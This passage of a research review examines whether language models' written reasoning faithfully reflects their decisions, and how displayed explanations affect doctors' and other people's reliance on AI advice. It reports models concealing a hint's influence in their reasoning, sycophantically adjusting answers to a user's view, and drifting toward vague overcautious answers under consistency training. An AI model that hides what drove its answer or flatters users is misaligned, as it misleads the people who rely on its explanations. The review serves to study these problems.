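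Much of a medical record is too uncertain for strict rules. *BONSAI* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) describes a system that builds a tree of claims and estimates how likely each one is. GPT-4o splits a possible answer into smaller claims, which form the branches of the tree, whereas the branches in a tree of thoughts are alternative next steps. Models also write short observations about the source material, each linked to a passage or a moment in a video, and a search program picks the most relevant ones for each small claim. GPT-4o gives the claim a starting score, then adjusts it after each observation and writes a one-sentence justification.

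One test used questions about television episodes. For the claim "Kara's brain activity is slowing down", the record reads, in shortened form:

| Time in the episode | Observation | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0:14 | The scan shows unusual activity in Kara's brain | 20% |
| 1:02 | Cameron sees that Kara is having a seizure | 10% |
| 1:15 | The activity is unusual because it is slowing down during the seizure | 90% |

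Fixed arithmetic then combines this score with those of the other small claims. If claims A and B together make up the answer H, and O is the evidence, the strict rule is

P(H | O) = P(A | B, O) × P(B | O)

Suppose the brain-activity claim is A, its 90% score already takes B into account, and B scores 50%. Multiplying the scores gives the answer 45%. This method penalises answers with many parts, so Sanders and Van Durme used the average for the television questions. The average here would be 70%, but an answer can score well on average even if one part is almost certainly false.

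A reader can see that the score jumped after the third observation and can check that observation by watching that moment of the episode. But nobody can see why GPT-4o gave a score of 90% rather than 70%. Its one-sentence justification is another chain of thought, so it may not reflect how the model chose the score. A model also wrote the observation, which nearly repeats the claim, so the score would have been just as high if that model had misread the dialogue.

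Another version of Bonsai replaces the arithmetic with a judge, GPT-4o, which reads all the small claims with their scores and picks an answer. This raised accuracy from 65.5% to 68.8% on the television questions and from 87.7% to 95.6% on school science. Sanders and Van Durme admit that the judge reduces transparency, yet their results table still marks this version as transparent. It shouldn't, because the displayed scores no longer determine the answer. GPT-4o scored 96.0% on a similar science test without a tree or evidence, so the judge may not have needed the claims to answer many of the questions.

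### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Most assistants will continue to write their reasoning and their answer in the same way, so other researchers try to improve the text through training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models on sets of related questions instead of one question at a time. A consistency function φ gives 0 if the answers to a set fit together and −1 if they don't. Training then maximises

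L(θ) + λ × E[φ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, L is the ordinary training objective, E[φ] is the average consistency and λ sets how much consistency counts.

For a chain of thought, the related question changes a factor that the model described as decisive. If the hospital assistant writes that it recommends a scan because of the anaemia, the software gives the assistant the same record with a normal haemoglobin value. If the assistant still recommends the scan just as urgently, φ is −1.

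Pres and colleagues propose this framework without testing it, and they list several dangers. A model could avoid contradictions by giving vague, overcautious answers, so they keep the ordinary objective in the formula. Consistency may also reduce performance on tasks that need flexibility. They cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with the user.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to give reasoning that helps predict their answers to altered questions. A second language model, the simulator, reads a question, the first model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts how the first model would answer an altered question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. In the main experiments, the original question contained a hint and the altered one didn't,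 so the reasoning had to reveal whether the hint had changed the answer. When it didn't, the model rewrote the reasoning to state the hint's influence. Training then made the rewritten text more likely and the original less likely.

The training experiments used gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. Before training, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on a set of logic questions. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A score that combines detection and false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. Accuracy usually fell by only one or two points.

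In one example, a model is asked whether a woman was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the user thinks she wasn't. After training, the model writes that the act was wrong but that it will adjust its answer to the user's view. The earlier reasoning also mentioned the user's opinion, contrary to what Hase and Potts say, but it presented "no" as the model's own judgement. The new text is still an improvement because it correctly indicates that the model would have answered "yes" without the hint.

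The gains carried over to persuasive hints that the models hadn't seen in training, but the skill is narrow. For the largest Qwen model, the combined score rose from 34% to 72% with persuasive hints, but only from 53% to 57% with hints that argued against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes, such as replacing "most" with "least" in the question. The simulator's accuracy improved by only about two points, and on two of the four sets the answers had become more predictable while the reasoning contributed nothing extra. Training on one type of change didn't help with the other. The models seem to have learned to admit to being persuaded, not to describe their own behaviour in general. An assistant trained this way might disclose a consultant's note in favour of a scan but not a note against one.

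### Rewarding steps that the answer needs

Basu and Chakraborty propose a reward based on their deletion test. During reinforcement learning, software deletes a random step from the model's reasoning. The model gets a reward if its answer changes and a penalty if it doesn't. A second version adds a mathematical constraint that should stop training from making the reasoning less faithful.

Basu and Chakraborty tried both versions using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 school maths problems. The average reward was −0.141 for the first version and −0.129 for the second, compared with −0.343 for training on correct answers alone. These figures don't show that the remedy works, because the paper treats the reward as a measure of task performance in one place and of dependence on the steps in another. It
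 gives no accuracy figures, and Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that they still need to repeat the deletion test after training.

The paper's only related measurement is discouraging. It compares the model's answer probabilities with and without a reasoning step, and zero means that the step makes no difference. During training, it stayed at 0.0000035. The constraint requires this value to stay above −0.05, but the value can never be negative, so the constraint is always met and cannot provide the promised guarantee.

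Even if the reward worked, it would penalise an assistant for stating a true finding twice and favour recommendations that fail whenever a sentence is missing. Basu and Chakraborty also found weak evidence that models whose answers depend more on their steps are easier to mislead. These models agreed more often with a wrong answer attached to their own reasoning, but with only 11 models this could be chance (p = 0.09).

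### Whether gains on one measure carry over

A model trained in these ways may learn to do well on the chosen measure without giving a truer account of its reasoning. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested part of this concern in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a procedure called FaithMATE. They had a model write 40 chains of thought for each question, scored them with one measure, and kept the best and the worst. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chains or to prefer the best to the worst, and scored it on the other measures too.

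Four of the measures test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with dots. A fifth, unlearning, tests whether the answer depends on knowledge in the model's weights. A sixth, CC-SHAP, served only for evaluation. The models were Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions were multiple choice.

Preference training improved the measure it targeted in 29 of 30 cases, and imitation did so in 26 of 30. The gains were small. One of the larger ones was in Llama's unlearning score on science questions, which rose from 0.22 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by an average of six to eight points on the science questions and hardly changed on the logic questions, although one version of Llama lost nearly five points there.

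Gains on one text measure carried over to another in only 96 of 144 cases. Some measures conflict. For example, training on planted mistakes worsened the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases, probably because a model that learns to react to altered text also reacts to harmless changes in wording.

Sun and colleagues report that dependence on the weights is the more reliable training target, because training on it improves dependence on the text more consistently than the reverse. Their counts provide little support for this claim. Training on a text measure improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on the unlearning score improved the text measures and CC-SHAP in 47 of 55 (85%). The second count excludes a version of Llama in which four of the five scores got worse, and including it lowers the result to 48 of 60 (80%).

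The variation in the gains is better evidence for the asymmetry. Training on a text measure improved the unlearning score by between about a fifth and four fifths as much as training on unlearning directly, depending on the text measure and the questions. Training on unlearning also improved the four text measures somewhat more often than training on another text measure did, in 36 of 48 cases (75%) compared with 67%. That advantage is modest given that the unlearning measure takes 20 minutes per question, while cutting the chain short takes a twentieth of a second.

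Even gains that carry over to other measures don't settle the objection, because all the measures may reward the same superficial improvement. Sun and colleagues read the chains of reasoning that had changed most and found that the gains shared by several text measures came mainly from reasoning that agreed better with the answer. Before training, Qwen chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health, but wrote that the benefits might be mostly cosmetic. After training, it argued that rest is good for health and that a spa trip therefore fits. The second text supports the answer more convincingly, but it may be no more accurate about why the model chose it. Sun and colleagues don't claim that their measures are valid. They also left out hint tests because the results depend so much on the grader, so nobody knows whether the trained models disclose more of what influences them.

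Hase and Potts's method is less vulnerable to the objection because it checks the reasoning against what the model does when the question changes. A persuasive text that omits the consultant's note would lead the simulator to the wrong prediction. But the method protects only against the kinds of influence someone has thought to test.

### What a buyer can use

A hospital that can only call a commercial model through its provider's interface can still build a system around a solver. The model writes the program, and the hospital runs it on its own computers. The hospital can show the doctor the full program even if the provider withholds the model's raw reasoning, and can translate the program back into English as a check. Bonsai also works through ordinary calls to a model, as long as fixed arithmetic, rather than a judge, produces the final answer.

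Developers can use the training methods only on models whose weights they can change. The cost can be low for an open model. Hase and Potts describe a small run on gpt-oss-20b that took two and a half hours, cost about $6.25 and raised the combined score from 0.47 to 0.82. A hospital would need to replace the exam questions and hints with altered patient records, and keep some types of alteration out of training to test whether the improvement extends to them.

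Without access to the weights, the hospital can change the prompt, but this is much less effective than training. Hase and Potts found that describing the prediction test to a Qwen model helped, but training beat the best prompt by 25 points. Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2, when labelling film reviews, to explain why each step was necessary. The model wrote about five more steps per review, but deleting a step changed the label in 15.4% of cases, compared with 14.1% under the ordinary prompt. Another prompt, which asked for the signs of approval or disapproval one by one, raised the share of deletions that changed the label from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

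## How the displays change people's decisions

More faithful reasoning steps help the hospital's patients only if seeing them helps doctors make better decisions. Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance.

### What an experiment has to compare

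To test a display, researchers need to know how often people are right alone, how often the system is right alone, and how often people are right with the advice, both with and without the display. They also have to separate the cases where the advice was right from those where it was wrong. Suppose the hospital assistant advises on 100 patients, each of whom either needs an urgent scan or doesn't, and is right about 80 of them:

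| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | – | – | 65 |
| Doctors with advice | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Doctors with advice and displayed steps | 72 | 14 | 78 |
| Assistant alone | 80 | 20 | 80 |

Doctors did better overall when they saw the assistant's reasoning steps, but the steps persuaded them more than they helped them tell good advice from bad. Doctors also accepted more of the wrong advice when they saw the steps, and they would have done better still by following the assistant every time.

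Whether this counts as over-reliance depends on the definition, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several that researchers use. One counts reliance as excessive when people accept advice more often than the system is right. These doctors met that definition, accepting 86% of the advice from a system that was right 80% of the time. Another counts reliance as excessive only when people accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The doctors accepted 70% of the wrong advice and 90% of the right advice, so they did not over-rely by that definition. A stricter definition also considers what each doctor would have decided without the advice, so researchers have to record that decision before showing the advice.

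### Highlights that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the AI alone had nearly always done better than the people it was helping. In one experiment, people identifying fake hotel reviews were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87% accurate.

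They therefore ran an experiment in which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online. Those who passed a screening test either judged 50 beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who got advice also saw the AI's confidence, and some saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, this was usually a set of words that LIME scored as influential, and for the LSAT it was a human-written argument of at most two sentences.

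On all three tasks, people with the AI's advice were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the advice and its confidence score, and 88% with highlights added. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out. Poor highlights can't fully explain the lack of improvement, because highlights that a researcher chose by hand did no better.

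The book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to trust it less. People got immediate feedback after every answer, which doctors rarely get.

People's opinions of the displays were a poor guide to whether the displays improved their decisions. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw one kind of handwritten explanation called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

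### A readable model whose mistakes were harder to notice

LIME highlights may misrepresent the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether perfectly faithful displays do better, using models that are readable by design, in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a simple weighted sum. Only some could see the weights, and the sum used either two features or eight. All versions gave the same rounded prices for the apartments in the test, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation.

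People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its prices more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments in the test had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the weights corrected these prices less than people who couldn't.

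In the fourth experiment, some people also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them, seeing the weights was almost no disadvantage. Without the note, the visible formula had probably taken up the attention people needed to notice the odd layout. A points sheet on the hospital's screen could likewise lead a doctor to check the sum and overlook something unusual about the patient.

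### Clinicians and biased models

If a display highlighted a letterhead as an influential input, a doctor would see that the recommendation had no medical basis. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a similar display, heat maps, in a 2023 study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians saw X-rays and other details of real patients with respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician got advice from a reasonably accurate model on some patients and from a deliberately biased one on others. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see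 heat maps with the advice and 231 to see the advice alone.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, by about nine with them. The heat maps thus reduced the loss by only about two points, although some clearly highlighted bones instead of lungs.

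A bright patch of bone is less conspicuous than a letterhead, and a clinician may mistake it for a blurry picture of the lungs. Jabbour makes the related point that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before they can use it. The hospital's yellow marks on a letter would be easier to read, but this experiment gives little reason to rely on doctors to discount advice when its marks are in the wrong place.

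Adding a heat map to an accurate model's prediction doesn't seem to improve people's decisions much. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies in the review (15.7%) rated as having a low risk of bias.

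### Explanations, sources and certainty scores in fact-checking

Language models can add a written explanation and links to sources to their answers. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested such answers on people answering questions. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study and reports that people relied less on wrong answers when those answers listed sources, and felt more confident in their own answers. But they opened any of the sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The list may therefore have helped mostly because the sources looked credible, and a model can attach a credible-looking source that it never used.

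Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to assess eight claims. For each claim, one screen showed an AI verdict of true or false, a certainty score and two documents of evidence that people could open with a click. One group also got an explanation of the verdict. Another got an explanation of the score, describing which passages had raised or lowered it. The third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the score. For each claim, people chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

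| Share of verdicts used | Restated verdict only | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| When the AI was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, but the explanations did change what people read. Among those without a real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% in the other two groups. A doctor who gets a fluent summary may likewise be less likely to open the referral letter.

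64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and people reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people judge the AI successfully. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had no comparison group without the evidence. People still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Some judged the documents by superficial signs, such as whether they contained statistics, because the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

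The certainty scores influenced people even though they didn't help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. The researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, but people used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. A poorly calibrated score of 0.8 on the hospital's screen could easily sway doctors in the same way.

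### Adding the display after the advice

Most experiments compare different groups of people, but Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effects of advice and its explanation separately in the same people. They asked 27 people to find the missing panel in visual patterns. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

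| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's advice made people more accurate. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate, so asking people how sure they feel is a poor way to test an explanation.

In a second experiment, 100 people solved ten such puzzles each, in five groups of 20. The AI was right on six of the ten. People were right 24.6% of the time without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no form of support was significantly better than the answer alone. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its probabilities for all the options found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who read a written explanation. This fits the idea that fluent text makes errors harder to notice, but the difference narrowly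 missed statistical significance. The written explanations also came from a different model than the probabilities, so the difference may be due to that model making more tempting mistakes.

The LSAT produced the opposite result. Eighty people answered ten questions each, again with an AI that was right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
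|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires, and only the group that saw them scored above the AI's own 60%. This is the clearest success among these experiments, but it comes from four groups of 20 people, and no group worked without AI to show whether the groups were equally good at the questions. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

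People find it particularly hard to notice what a fluent text leaves out. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and gave them advice with a key step deliberately removed. Those who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but often missed important information. In a second study of 300 people, the researchers showed the advice to a randomly chosen group, and seeing it increased people's confidence in the AI and in themselves.

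### Deciding whether to let the system act alone

Sometimes people have to decide whether to trust a system before they see its answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of delegation in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one type of round, an agent could answer for its team without asking, and wrong answers lost points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after hearing about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

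Teams had to decide whether to mute the agent before it answered, so an explanation of its answer couldn't help them and they could only go by its record. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. Those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, although 73% of the muting decisions came too late.

In the other type of round, the team gave its own answer, saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then made a final choice. Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, and picking the better agent for every question would have given the right answer 77.6% of the time. Teams abandoned a right answer for an agent's wrong one in 1.7% of cases and failed to adopt an agent's right answer in 3.9%. The paper is inconsistent about what these percentages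 are shares of, so they are hard to compare with rates from other studies.

The confidence scores were of little use. When teams cited a score as the reason for a choice, the choice was right only 52.3% of the time. The scores came from agents with different designs, so one agent's 90% could mean something different from another's. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question were more useful, and teams who read them gave up wrong answers 12% more often. This is only a correlation, and better agents may also have written better explanations. Teams were also drawn to superficial features such as quotations, which didn't predict accuracy as well as coherent reasoning did.

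### Six layouts for the same reasoning

Lim and colleagues tested which layout of a solution, such as raw reasoning, a plan or a list of subproblems, best helps people find mistakes. GPT-5 solved school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles in six formats, and the researchers kept the 27 problems it solved correctly in every format. They planted a single error, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, in some of the solutions to nine of these problems. Fifty participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for errors in solutions in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without.

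| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted errors located | Would rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority answer from several chains, with agreement score | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan-and-solve (a plan, then its execution) | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
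| Least-to-most (subproblems in order of difficulty) | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Buffer of thoughts (a general template, then its use) | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Plan-and-solve was the most popular format, but people located only 57.1% of the planted errors in it and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions. With plain step-by-step text, they located 95.5% and gave false alarms on 7.7%. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't match what helps them check.

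Some of these differences come down to only a few responses. Thirteen people liked plan-and-solve best, and 11 liked plain text best. Each person judged each format only once in the error test, so the false-alarm rates probably represent about 5 of 26 judgements for plan-and-solve and 2 of 26 for plain text. The gap in locating errors is much harder to attribute to chance, since it corresponds to roughly 21 of 22 errors located in plain text and 12 of 21 in plan-and-solve.

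Participants' opinions were also more accurate than the headline suggests. They most often picked plain text as the best format for detecting errors. For locating errors, they most often picked least-to-most, which was actually the second best despite its false alarms.

The study doesn't show how well doctors would do. Students checked short problems that averaged about four steps, and each faulty solution had exactly one deliberately inserted error. Errors that a model makes itself may fit the surrounding text better and be harder to spot. The formats also differed in length and wording, so layout may not fully explain the results. The researchers had asked participants to look for errors, and a busy doctor may not do so. Still, the results are a good reason for a hospital to test plain text before it pays for an elaborate diagram. In the experiments with Hippo and ReTrace, people also liked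 structured views, but the experiments didn't show that these views helped them judge answers better.

### Displays that make an answer cheap to check

In their 2024 article *In search of verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed a general reason for such mixed results. As Lim and colleagues summarise it, explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people verify only if it takes little enough effort.

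Whether a display helps people check the AI's answer explains many of the results. A heat map on an X-ray doesn't let a clinician verify a diagnosis of pneumonia. Visible weights let people check the model's arithmetic but give them little help in judging what an apartment is worth. It is easier to check an argument about an LSAT question against the question than to check a written description of a visual pattern against the picture. Effort may also explain why few people followed the links in Kim and colleagues' study while most opened the documents in Warren and colleagues' experiment, where the text was one click away on the same screen.

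Other results fit less well. The handwritten LSAT explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were also arguments that people could compare with the question, but they didn't improve accuracy. When Cohen and colleagues reused explanations from that experiment, the explanations did much worse than the language model's. Perhaps the explanations, at two sentences, were too short for people to check anything, but it's easy to find such reasons after the fact. A proper test would measure how long people need to verify an answer with each display and predict from this which display will help, before running the experiment.

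Easier access to information doesn't always lead to better decisions either. Figliè and colleagues had 134 industrial decision-makers answer questions about factory data using a chatbot or a dashboard. The chatbot reduced the mental effort they reported, but neither tool made them consistently more accurate.

According to the theory, the hospital should link each displayed step to its source. A doctor who clicks on step 1 and sees the sentence about the patient's weight can confirm it in seconds. Doctors would also catch an invented family history this way. The links wouldn't verify step 5, because nothing in the record establishes whether the patient has a tumour, which is what the scan is meant to find out.

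### Making people think first

If people don't check advice, a designer can make them commit to an answer before they see the advice. Miller describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) with three such "cognitive forcing" strategies. The strategies slightly reduced over-reliance, especially by helping people disregard wrong recommendations, but did not significantly improve overall performance. They reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them least.

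Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar benefit in their third experiment, where people estimated each price before they saw the model. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than such participants did in the first two experiments. The evidence is indirect because the comparison is between experiments rather than randomly assigned groups.

Committing to an answer first can also make people stick to their mistakes. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, teams always answered before seeing the agents' suggestions. When a team's first answer was wrong and one agent agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. A doctor who has already written "no scan needed" may likewise look for support in whatever the assistant displays.

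Miller's own proposal, hypothesis-driven support, removes the recommendation. The system helps the person narrow down the options and presents evidence for and against each one they want to consider. In the hospital case, the doctor might name a bowel tumour and coeliac disease. The assistant would then list the findings in the record for and against each diagnosis, without choosing a diagnosis itself. Miller argues that this suits how experts decide, since they tend to think of a few likely explanations and then look for evidence about each. It should also keep them from fixating on the machine's answer. He intends it for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options.

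His 2023 paper sets out this idea without testing it. He mentions a survey during a talk, in which all but three of more than 100 people preferred an adviser who gives evidence to one who gives answers. This is weak support for the idea, because people in these experiments often liked displays that didn't help them.

The closest test of Miller's design among these experiments is only partly encouraging. Bansal and colleagues showed some participants highlights for both possible labels of a review. In a pilot study, this reduced both the harm when the AI was wrong and the benefit when it was right. However, these participants still saw a recommendation, so the experiment didn't test the central part of the design.

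Arguments on both sides can also make good and bad options harder to tell apart, as in the rating experiments by Palta and colleagues. Miller wants the system to present findings from the case, not just arguments. But a language model would still choose and word the findings, and the clinic's name could influence that choice without appearing on the screen. To test whether the design protects against this, a hospital would have to include cases in which the assistant's evidence favours the wrong diagnosis, and compare the doctors' decisions with the decisions they make alone and when given an ordinary recommendation.
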